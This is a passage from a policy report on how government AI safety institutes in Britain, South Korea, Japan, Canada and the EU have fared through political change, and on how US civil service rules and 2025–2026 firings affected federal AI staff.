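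The institute attracts strong staff through special pay and hiring terms. Its job advertisements have offered a technical talent allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary, and it tells applicants that it can "operate like a startup" inside government. It also offers them computing power and early access to models, which few employers outside the AI companies can match. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing leading specialists into government despite paying less than the private sector. A minister could still close the institute, but its expertise gave ministers a reason to keep it and would be hard to rebuild if the specialists left.

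There is more evidence that the institute is useful to the security agencies. Its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, and Transformer reported that they routinely find weaknesses that other government agencies overlook. Demand for that skill was rising when Burnham spoke to the committee. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and a recent attack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. An office that can help with such attacks has powerful supporters, which Carpenter's theory of reputation requires.

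Burnham probably also wanted everything to do with the direction of AI policy near him, and the institute had more AI expertise than any other part of government. Its security value can't fully explain why he moved it to the Cabinet Office, because cybersecurity policy is just as important to the agencies and he sent that to the culture department. The official case for moving the institute and AI strategy also focused on growth and better public services, and barely mentioned danger.

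The institute therefore survived mainly because ministers found it useful and no party opposed it. Special hiring terms made it useful, and permanent officials kept it running when governments changed. If that is right, its strength depends on prime ministers continuing to worry about AI.

### The AI law that hasn't arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent body at arm's length from ministers.

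Ministers then delayed the bill. Early in 2025 the press reported that they wanted to stay aligned with Trump, and by June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory powers. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A year later Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit to any specific legislation.

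Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still can't compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. They think this way of working is under threat. In his statement of 30 November, Burnham also relied on voluntary cooperation, asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation. The cybersecurity bill he promised in the same statement has penalties, but it covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. The statement includes no comparable duties for frontier model developers.

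Critics therefore suspect that the institute has become a substitute for regulation. When ministers are asked what they are doing about dangerous AI, they can point to a respected team of scientists, and the team's success makes a law seem less urgent. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The institute grew while the bill was delayed, which is consistent with the critics' suspicion. But the fear of annoying Trump and the argument over copyright would explain the delay just as well, and both would have existed without the institute.

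Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He meant that laws need expert institutions behind them. The comparison is awkward for the government because the inspectors had a law to enforce, while the institute has experts but no such law.

There is a reasonable case for keeping access voluntary. Companies may show more to a tester who can't fine them, and the weaknesses that British staff found in Mythos and GPT-5.6 suggest that voluntary access can be extensive. A British law requiring companies to share models with British testers also probably could not have overridden the American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

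The case is weaker when a company stops cooperating. If a developer withdrew because it decided the institute's tests were delaying its releases, and its rivals followed so as not to be slower to market, the institute would still have its budget, its hundred specialists and its place beside the prime minister, but it would have to test models after their public release. Money is another source of pressure. The Treasury's October package relies on up to £200 million in model credits for the new biosecurity laboratory from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the institute examines.

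Kyle's abandoned plan would have dealt with some of this. Independence would have made it harder for a minister to suppress a finding, and legal duties would have replaced goodwill. But an arm's-length body might not have been in the Cabinet Office in November 2026, able to write to the prime minister on a Sunday and have him read the letter to Parliament the next day.

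## AI safety bodies in South Korea, Japan, Canada and the European Union

South Korea has written its AI safety institute into law, which neither Britain nor the United States has done. The European Union gave its AI Office duties under a binding regulation. Japan and Canada created their institutes by government decision. All four bodies opened in 2024, and each jurisdiction has since had a new leader or a new term of office, so the bodies can be roughly compared by legal basis.

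| Body | Opened | Legal basis | Political change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | President from a rival party, June 2025 | Same name and director, new company agreements |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | A prime minister's instruction | New prime ministers in 2024 and 2025, same party | Same name and director, much more money |
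| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | A government decision | New prime minister in March 2025, same party | Institute kept, AI bill lapsed |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | A Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | New Commission in December 2024, same president | Office kept, plan to delay some of the Act's rules |

### South Korea

The South Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the institute already existed, so the Act codified something the executive had built. Since 2024, supporters of the US institute have wanted Congress to codify it too.

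In between, President Yoon Suk Yeol had tried to impose martial law. The Assembly impeached him, the Constitutional Court removed him, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party took office in June 2025. AI was one of the areas where policy changed direction under Lee, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026).

The institute kept its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, and continued testing models. It examined 42 between January 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes Yoon's removal and most of Lee's first year (이, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, ZDNet Korea, 2026). Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed cooperation agreements with the institute or its parent ministry between April and June 2026.

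The institute also became more open as its American counterpart became less so. It had published little more than the names of the 42 models and the types of test. In June 2026 it released detailed results from a joint study with Singapore of how AI agents leak sensitive data, but did not name the models. Kim promised to publish as much as possible in future unless the company concerned refused.

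Lee's side rewrote part of the Act. The original version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025) provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Committee. In the amended version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), that body has become the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Article 12 is headed "AI Safety Institute" in both. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period (Chung, 2026, in *APAA e-Newsletter (Issue No. 53, June 2026)*). The ministry has already started a review, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

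Lee's party already held a majority in the National Assembly when the Act passed, so as president Lee inherited a law that his own side had helped to make. As with Lewis's statutory agencies, the law and the political support came together, which makes it hard to credit the statute alone with the institute's survival through a bitter change of party.

The statute has also done little to strengthen the institute. It had six technical evaluators in September 2026, according to *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), a report in the Seoul business newspaper 이데일리 that compared them with 200 people in Britain. That comparison is probably unfair, because Japanese officials count only about 90 specialists among the UK institute's roughly 200 staff, but that is still fifteen times the Korean number.

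Kim had expected funding to rise sharply in 2026, according to Yoo's *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025). The government's budget plan for 2027 gives AI safety and trust as a whole 27.4 billion won, less than 0.5% of the more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure. A member of Lee's own party asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator on AI, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The science ministry promised to announce a safety plan in December.

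The institute's other weakness is access to models before release, which Kim still described as a problem to solve in a ZDNet Korea interview for the institute's second anniversary (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He said that companies don't grant access just because the institute wants to test something, and that it would have to gain access through diplomacy and changes to the rules. He also stressed that the institute can't approve or stop a release. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposed amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use and publish its findings. The US institute has agreements to test five developers' models before release, although it has no statute.

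### Japan

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of a Japanese AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later inside IPA, a government technology agency. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida in October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba a year later. All three led the Liberal Democratic Party, so the institute has been through two changes of prime minister but no change of ruling party.

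The institute's most visible features did not change. It still had "safety" in its name in July 2026, and its own presentation (J-AISI, 2026) lists the same executive director as in 2024, Akiko Murakami, who is also an executive at an insurance group. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work.

But Japan's AI Safety Institute had little capacity for a new prime minister to damage. In an April 2026 assessment, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute could not build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. The institute did not check models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. A dataset that it supplied to other countries came from the National Institute of Informatics, and contractors including the electronics company NEC had built a testing tool that the institute released under its own name. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage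 of people and money, which had left the institute mostly writing guides for companies.

Under Kishida and Ishiba, the institute survived on paper but never had much of a function. That changed under Takaichi. Within days of her taking office, the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods. In December 2025 she told two of her ministers to aim for 200 staff, similar in size to its British counterpart. The institute's funding rose from 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to 8.8 billion yen in the next one, about 23 times as much.

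Japan's AI Safety Institute had 31 staff, including people it shared with other bodies, according to the April assessment. The draft roadmap would increase that to 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half of what Takaichi asked for. Ministries would lend some of the new staff for only a year or two.

The money isn't secure either, because a supplementary budget tops up spending for a single year and the next one could leave the institute out. A committee of the ruling party had asked for steady annual grants and for the Cabinet Office to become one of the institute's supervising ministries. Officials noted that the second request would need a change in the law. Japan's institute has gained more from a change of leader than any other body in this section, but a less interested successor could let those gains lapse.

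### Canada

Justin Trudeau's government created the Canadian institute in November 2024 and put it in the innovation department. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* gives the institute's funding as C$50 million over five years. According to The Logic, when the institute was new, officials had not yet decided which risks it would test for or whether it would try to examine models before release.

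Trudeau also had a bill to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which had been before Parliament since 2022. It lapsed without being voted down in January 2025, when he announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. Mark Carney, from the same Liberal Party, became prime minister in March and won an election in April.

Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, showed little interest in reviving it. He said the government would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and encourage businesses to use AI, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*. That position could have meant trouble for Canada's AI safety institute.

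In July 2025 Solomon announced that Canada's institute would contribute $1 million to the UK institute's project on AI alignment, according to the Government of Canada (2025). In September, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) gave him an argument for defending the institute in Parliament, which was that safety was critical to public trust. A government that wants people to adopt AI can accept that argument without accepting that it should regulate AI companies.

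The Carney government's 2025 budget committed nearly $926 million over five years to public computing infrastructure for AI, about 18 times the institute's funding. But BetaKit's *Minister Solomon* explains that $800 million of that came from Trudeau's earlier plan.

Canada's institute was already open when the prime minister left, but the measure that would have bound companies was unfinished, as Biden's reporting rule was when he left office. This happened in Canada without a change of party.

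### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office by its own decision in early 2024. The office is an administrative unit inside the Commission, so a future Commission could reorganise it. Its main duties are much harder to remove because they come from the AI Act, a regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024 and that applies directly across the EU.

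Under the Act, the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models through the AI Office. From August 2026 the Commission could demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refused. The British, American and South Korean institutes lack these powers.

The European Union had the mildest political change of the four. Voters elected a new European Parliament in June 2024 and a new Commission took office that December, but Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president. Her previous Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. In November 2025, the new Commission announced a plan to delay the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI by 16 months, according to a survey of foreign policy by Japan's Cabinet Office. These rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, and most were due to apply in August 2026.

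Von der Leyen could not change the dates in an EU regulation alone, because that takes the agreement of the Parliament and the member governments. Meanwhile, companies had to plan around a deadline that might move, and that uncertainty can weaken a rule before anyone amends it.

The plan did less harm to the AI Office than to the Act itself. It meant that the whole Act would not be enforced early, but it left the office's legal powers intact. National authorities do most of the enforcement on high-risk systems, while the office deals mainly with general-purpose models. As part of the same simplification, the Commission also proposed giving the office more systems to supervise.

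### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

All four bodies belong to an international network that the United States launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won a second term. Britain, Australia, France, Kenya and Singapore are also members. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

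In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) quotes the official explanation, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. In Yoo's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025), Kim gave much the same reason and added that the British had led the calls for a new name.

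A less flattering explanation is that the new name made it easier for Trump's officials to stay. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The timing fits either explanation, and both may be true. South Korea, Japan and Canada didn't rename their institutes to match.

The network survived, and J-AISI still listed all ten members, including the United States, in July 2026. The members have met in Seoul and published shared advice on evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using the network to share test results and agree on common standards, 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*.

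Membership gives an institute colleagues and methods, but it doesn't protect the institute from its own government. The other nine members could not stop American officials from pausing the US institute's publications. Institutes seem to help each other more by serving as a comparison. Japan's ruling party told its government to use the UK institute as a benchmark, Takaichi made its staff numbers her target, and South Korean critics used the same figure to embarrass their own government. A British government that cut the institute would therefore also weaken the case of advocates abroad.

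### Statute or party agreement

None of the four bodies is known to have closed, whether or not it has a basis in statute. Japan's body, which is based on a prime minister's instruction rather than a statute, gained the most money after a change of leader. South Korea's has its own article in an act of parliament but only six evaluators. Agreement among the people in power explains these outcomes better than legal form does.

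Statutes may still help these bodies survive a hostile government, but these transitions didn't test that, because none of the successors is known to have wanted to close the body. Only South Korea changed ruling party, and the winning party had already backed the law. Trump is the closest example of a hostile successor in any country, but the US institute had no statute, so its case doesn't test statutory protection either.

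The EU case is better evidence of how a law can expand what a safety body is able to do, because the AI Act lets the Commission require access to AI models. How well this works will depend on whether officials use the power against a large developer and how they respond if the developer's home government objects.

The sample is too small to support many more conclusions. Together with the American and British institutes, these four bodies have existed for a combined total of about 16 years. If each of the six had faced the average risk of closure in Lewis's data on US agencies, about 3.8% a year, there would be about a 54% chance that all of them would still be open. At double that risk, the chance would be about 28%. The two bodies with a basis in legislation, in South Korea and the EU, have existed for less than five years combined. Even if each had faced a 10% risk of closure every year,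 both would probably still be open today.

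## Job protections, workforce cuts and who stayed

The South Korean newspaper that counted six evaluators in Seoul counted 34 in the United States. Losing a dozen people could leave a team of that size unable to do its work. Employment law determines whom a new government can dismiss. Whether the others resign depends more on what they think of that government and what other jobs they could get.

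### How an agency dismisses career staff

Most employees of private American companies work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any legal reason or for no reason. The president's roughly 4,000 political appointees are in much the same position. Until 2026, agencies could generally dismiss the other federal workers, who number about 2 million, only for reasons such as misconduct or poor performance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026).

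Congress built civil servants' protection against dismissal over nearly a century. Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, traces it to an 1883 law against firing staff for political reasons. A 1912 law required agencies to show that a dismissal would make the service more efficient. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 set the current procedure. An agency must normally give 30 days' written notice with its reasons, and the employee has at least a week to reply. If the agency goes ahead, the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where the agency must prove its case. Candela, a former Justice Department lawyer, has her own case before the board.

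An official who disliked the opinions of twelve engineers would have to build a separate case for dismissing each one, and their opinions wouldn't count as cause. But the law doesn't protect their assignments. A new director can tell someone who tests models for weapons risks to write purchasing guidance instead, and refusing would be cause for dismissal.

### Weaker protection for new and specially hired staff

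New employees usually spend their first year on probation, when an agency can dismiss them by stating in writing what was wrong with their work or conduct. They can appeal only on narrow grounds, such as that they were dismissed for partisan reasons. Under a change Trump made in April 2025, they now lose their jobs when probation ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them would serve the public interest.

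In February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, pressed other agencies to fire probationary staff in large numbers. Fortune (2025) reported that 220,000 federal workers had less than a year in their jobs as of March 2024, the latest official count. About 25,000 people lost their jobs, many through form letters that cited poor performance.

Unions led by AFGE, a federal employees' union, sued. In March 2025, Judge William Alsup ordered the government to reinstate the workers, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in April. In September, Alsup ruled that OPM had no right to direct the firings because Congress gave each agency the power to dismiss its own staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). He told agencies to correct the workers' personnel files but didn't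 order them to reinstate the workers. He acknowledged that many of them had found other jobs by then, according to People's World's *Government workers, AFSCME cheer judge’s ruling against Trump’s firings*.

The government appealed, and Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that in August 2026 its lawyers told the appeal court the workers were "simply out of luck". AFGE says thousands returned to work because of its lawsuit. Even so, a ruling in September would have done little to help a small technical office that lost half its engineers in February.

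Many technical specialists also give up some job security when they join. The Department of Commerce says agencies can use one form of "excepted" hiring when the usual competitive process is impractical. This can help an agency recruit someone who would otherwise take an industry job before the paperwork was finished. But most people hired this way who don't have veterans' preference must wait two years instead of one for full appeal rights, and they may find it harder to move to an ordinary civil service post.

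### Layoffs

In a reduction in force, the government's term for a layoff, an agency abolishes posts without having to show that anyone performed poorly. Under the long-standing rules, it ranks employees who do similar work by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. Those ranked lowest leave first, normally with 60 days' notice.

Long service protects employees in a layoff only if comparable posts remain. If an agency treats a small office as a separate unit and closes all of it, the most experienced engineers lose their jobs along with the newest. A layoff is therefore a more practical way to remove a whole team than a series of individual dismissals, but it is harder to hide and gives opponents more time to go to court. In May 2025, AFGE and its allies won a court order pausing Trump's wider layoff plans. The Supreme Court later suspended that order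 too, but the union says agencies never carried out most of the layoffs it had covered.

### Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career

In October 2020, two weeks before an election he lost, Trump signed an order creating a new category of federal job called Schedule F. It would have let agencies move career staff who influenced policy into the new category and then dismiss them without the usual procedure. Biden revoked the order two days after taking office, according to FEDweek. In April 2024, his administration issued a regulation to protect career staff from a similar scheme.

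Trump revived Schedule F on his first day back in office in 2025, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. His officials had to undo Biden's regulation, so they published a proposal and took comments. OPM received more than 40,500 comments, and about 94% opposed the change, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). The final rule took effect on 9 March 2026, almost 14 months after the inauguration. Biden's executive order against Schedule F ended on Trump's first day, but the regulation probably protected career staff for most of another year.

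The new schedule covers jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" whose holders don't normally change with the president. Staff in these jobs remain career employees, but they lose the right to appeal against dismissal. OPM has promised that hiring will follow much the same procedures as before, though its *Templates* include a notice to successful applicants that their service "will be at-will".

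On 3 June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career, roughly tripling the number of people he could dismiss at will. OPM had originally expected about 50,000 to be moved. The change took effect the same day, according to a memo from OPM's director, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026), which lists a sample termination letter among its guidance.

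In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the law professor Nick Bednar (2026) found more than 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page appendix, some held by several people. He reports that 97% of the positions are at or above the highest grade of the ordinary pay scale, and many involve managing others. The Commerce Department, which contains the US institute, is among the five departments with the most listed positions. OMB, which writes the government's instructions on using AI, listed 137 positions from a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed only 81 from more than 74,000 employees.

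Most engineers who run tests are probably too junior for this first list, but the people who lead them may not be. A scientific job doesn't guarantee exemption either, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed epidemiologists and health scientists. Bednar thinks the administration started with senior managers because listing them would be easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins.

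At least four unions and advocacy groups have sued. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, argues that Congress wrote the exception for "policy-making" jobs to cover political appointees, not career staff. Opponents also argue that job protection is a kind of property, which the Constitution bars the government from taking without a hearing. Bednar expects these arguments to do better in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court. One of the cases was still undecided in late October, when Justice Connection's *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights* (2026) called for a prompt ruling.

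### The president's own power to dismiss

The administration has also dismissed some career staff without using any schedule or procedure, citing only Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power. Judge Jesse Furman, who heard former prosecutor Maurene Comey's case, could find no such removal of a career civil servant between 1883 and 1978, according to SDNY Blog. In October 2026 he ruled that these dismissals violate both civil service law and the separation of powers, as Wagner reports in *Judge* (2026).

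The Merit Systems Protection Board sided with the president in a case brought by two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, whose termination letters gave no reason. The full Federal Circuit, the court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to hear their appeal. In December another judge allowed a similar challenge to proceed, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026).

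The Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress can protect career staff from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection from at-will dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court left open how the ruling affects "inferior officers", who have some executive authority but answer to a more senior official. The reasoning in *Slaughter* may also affect ordinary civil service protections.

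An engineer who tests models probably isn't an officer, so the immediate risk to technical staff is small. The decision matters more for the design of future institutions. If Congress creates a commission to write and enforce rules for AI companies, it probably can't protect the commissioners from dismissal by the president. That protection might be legal for a body that only tested models and published the results, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Congress could still require the Senate to confirm a director, or require a minimum number of commissioners before a commission can act.

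*Slaughter* probably also lets the president dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board at will. If so, employees could keep their legal right of appeal but lose much of the protection it provides, because the president could fire board members over their decisions.

### Two engineers in the same office

A hypothetical testing office hired one machine learning engineer in July 2021 and another in July 2024, both through the ordinary competitive hiring process. The first has since become a senior manager.

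| Date | Hired in July 2021 | Hired in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The agency must show cause and allow an appeal | The agency can send a form letter |
| March and April 2025 | No change | If dismissed, may return under Alsup's order, until the Supreme Court suspends it |
| July 2025 | No change | If still employed and certified, completes probation and gains full appeal rights |
| September 2025 | No change | If dismissed, gets a corrected file but not the job |
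| June 2026 | May become an at-will employee | If still employed, probably keeps full appeal rights |

In February 2025, the 2021 hire was much safer than the newer engineer. By June 2026, the newer engineer may have been safer, because Schedule Policy/Career mainly affects senior people. If the newer engineer had come through excepted hiring without veterans' preference, they would not have had full appeal rights until July 2026. The agency could also have removed both at any time by closing the office.

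Someone who wanted a team to survive a transition would therefore try to hire well before an election, so that new staff finished probation before power changed hands. They would also avoid leaving all the team's knowledge with its most senior member.

### The AI hiring surge

Biden's drive to hire AI specialists came so late that many of the most recent recruits were still on probation when the firings began. His officials started recruiting in earnest after the executive order of October 2023, and by October 2024 the White House reported 250 hires, according to Lawfare. They planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025. An earlier forecast of 750 used a broader definition that included staff who support AI work. Brookings found that advertisements for technical jobs requiring AI skills rose from none in 2016 to 318 in 2024, about 9% of all technical openings.

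Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who joined the government in early 2024, helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reports her estimate that only about 10% of them, which would be about 25 people, were still in the federal government by late April 2025.

Her estimate isn't an official count, and she had resigned two months before she gave it. But other former officials agreed that most of the experts had gone, and even if twice as many stayed as she estimated, the government would still have lost four out of five.

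Probation alone can't explain a loss of that size. The 25,000 probationary staff who lost their jobs were about 11% of the 220,000 federal workers with less than a year of service. At that rate, the government would have lost about 28 of the 250 AI experts, not 225. Where the experts worked also mattered, because several technology offices were early targets of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. Some experts were on fixed-term appointments, which agencies also ended, and others chose to leave.

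Few of these 250 people were AI safety staff in any narrow sense. Bennett describes projects to shorten waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans keep track of their medical care. Their departure is therefore weak evidence of whether the new administration objected to AI safety. It does show that a government can lose specialists without being hostile to their work, because they were doing work the administration said it wanted. In the same month as Quirarte's estimate, Trump's budget office told agencies to recruit more people with practical experience of AI.

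### The technology offices and NIST

DOGE took over the US Digital Service, a White House unit that repaired failing government websites and software. On his first day Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service. The unit kept its initials and legal existence, but its purpose changed almost completely. The Associated Press reported that about 40 of its staff were laid off in February 2025 and that 21 others then resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to dismantle public services. The unit survived by Lewis's rule for agency deaths, even though most of the original team had gone.

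The General Services Administration closed 18F, a similar team that built digital services for other agencies, including a popular free system for filing taxes. Carpenter's theory of reputation does not easily explain why a team with a record of useful work and contacts across the government was closed, although the agencies that valued 18F's help were also losing staff and had little time to defend it.

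NIST seemed likely to be next. In February 2025 the press reported a plan to dismiss 497 of its probationary employees, and Lawfare cited Axios's warning that the cuts might "gut" the US institute. The reported figure doesn't show how many people actually left. The institute still had a strong technical team in mid-2026, so it seems to have avoided the worst of the feared losses, perhaps because Lutnick had found a use for it by June 2025.

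### What the workforce figures count

Government-wide totals vary. Nextgov's *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers* (2026), an opinion article, counts more than 270,000 departures through layoffs, forced resignations and buyouts, while Brookings reports a reduction of about 250,000. GAO warns that workforce figures can differ depending on when and how officials collected them.

Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a Partnership for Public Service estimate reported by the physics organisation AIP. This is the best available figure for science, but it counts all employees, so it doesn't show how many were scientists or engineers, or how many could evaluate a frontier model.

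Large departure totals also combine people who had no choice about leaving with people who had some. Early in 2025 the administration offered almost every federal employee the chance to resign and stay on the payroll until September. OPM told reporters in July that about 154,000 people had accepted. Their departures were officially voluntary, but many accepted because they expected to be laid off otherwise. AFGE complained in court that employees had to decide without reliable information.

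The cuts endangered services such as weather forecasting and drug approval, and by June 2025 the administration was "scrambling to rehire" many of the people it had dismissed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Weather forecasters are easier to rehire than AI specialists because they have fewer other employers to choose from.

### Do career staff leave after an election?

Before 2025, most career civil servants stayed when the presidency changed parties. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration files, which often show a person's party. It found that political appointees came and went with the president's party, but found no such cycle among civil servants. At any time, a large share of career staff belonged to the party that had lost the last presidential election.

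Senior staff are more sensitive to elections. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, 2021) used records of millions of employees from 1988 to 2011. It found that presidential elections made senior career employees more likely to leave, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. It also found some evidence that these departures encouraged people one level down to stay longer in the hope of promotion.

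The two results are compatible because senior executives are a tiny part of the civil service, so an increase in their departures would hardly change the average across 2 million people. But it could leave a small AI office without the one career official who knew how to get a test result to the right person in the White House.

Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker (2019) studied turnover among these top managers in *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*. Resignation can also be hard to tell from dismissal in this group because a president who wants to control an agency doesn't have to fire its career executives. A new agency head can stop inviting an executive to meetings or, after a 120-day waiting period, move them to a different job against their will. If the executive then retires, the records show a voluntary departure.

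Spenkuch and colleagues also asked whether people work less well under a president from the other party. They studied procurement officers, who manage government contracts, because the final cost of a contract can be compared with the original price. They compared each officer's results under different presidents, such as a registered Democrat's contracts under Obama and then under Trump. Cost overruns were about 8% higher when the officer and the president were from opposing parties, so if contracts typically ran $100,000 over budget, a mismatched officer's would run about $108,000 over. The researchers think lower morale is the most likely cause.

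The effect is modest, and testing AI models is very different from managing contracts. A model evaluator may care more about the subject than about the president's party. But someone who took a government job because they believed in AI safety may lose motivation faster than a procurement officer if a new director removes the word "safety" from the mission. Neither study covers 2025, when career staff faced a far higher risk of dismissal than in any year studied.

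### Pay and politics as reasons to leave

Low pay is the usual explanation for why the government struggles to keep AI experts. The ordinary federal pay scale was capped at about $195,000 a year in 2025, and leading AI companies often pay several times as much. The UK institute has special pay terms to narrow a similar gap.

But pay can't explain the timing of the departures. The pay gap was just as wide in October 2024, when the White House reported 250 new experts, as it was six months later, when most of them had gone. They had also accepted the lower salary only a year or so earlier. Their job security had changed, and so had the way they expected their managers to treat them.

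Quirarte's own case supports this. She had worked for several administrations in California, regarded her work as mostly non-political, and intended to stay under Trump. She resigned after 23 days. She told Bennett that people were "operating out of fear", and she didn't mention money.

Pay still affects who leaves. An engineer with an open offer from an AI company can resign more easily than a colleague with fewer prospects. An office whose staff are frightened will therefore tend to lose its most employable people first, and so lose a larger share of its ability than of its staff. Pay also makes the loss harder to reverse. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the National AI Initiative Office under Biden, expected many potential recruits to be wary of government work after seeing what happened to the last group.

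If this is right, higher salaries alone would not have saved the jobs of many of the 2024 hires, though they might help an office replace people afterwards. The special pay in the House bills to codify the US institute would not make experts' jobs more secure.

### The argument over easier removal

Supporters of easier removal argue that the democratic objection to insulating agencies also applies to individual officials, because voters can't remove a career official who obstructs the president they chose. Trump's June 2026 order calls the change "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". Supporters also complain that removing staff is too hard in practice, and OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the introduction to the final rule, reports that supervisors find it very difficult. A manager may well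 decide that documenting a poor performer's failings and then defending the removal on appeal isn't worth the effort.

The study of procurement officers gives this side some support, since it suggests that political mismatch costs money. But firing mismatched staff wouldn't necessarily save money, because the 8% is small compared with what an agency could lose by replacing an experienced officer with a beginner. And if presidents hired only people who agreed with them, all of those people would be mismatched after the next change of party.

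Critics reply that the order goes well beyond policy roles. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*, it covers personnel and budget officers, as well as lawyers who judge whether an agency's actions are legal. Bednar likewise found that much of the list concerned the internal running of agencies. The critics argue that if a president can dismiss a lawyer for judging an action illegal, other legal limits on the president also become weaker.

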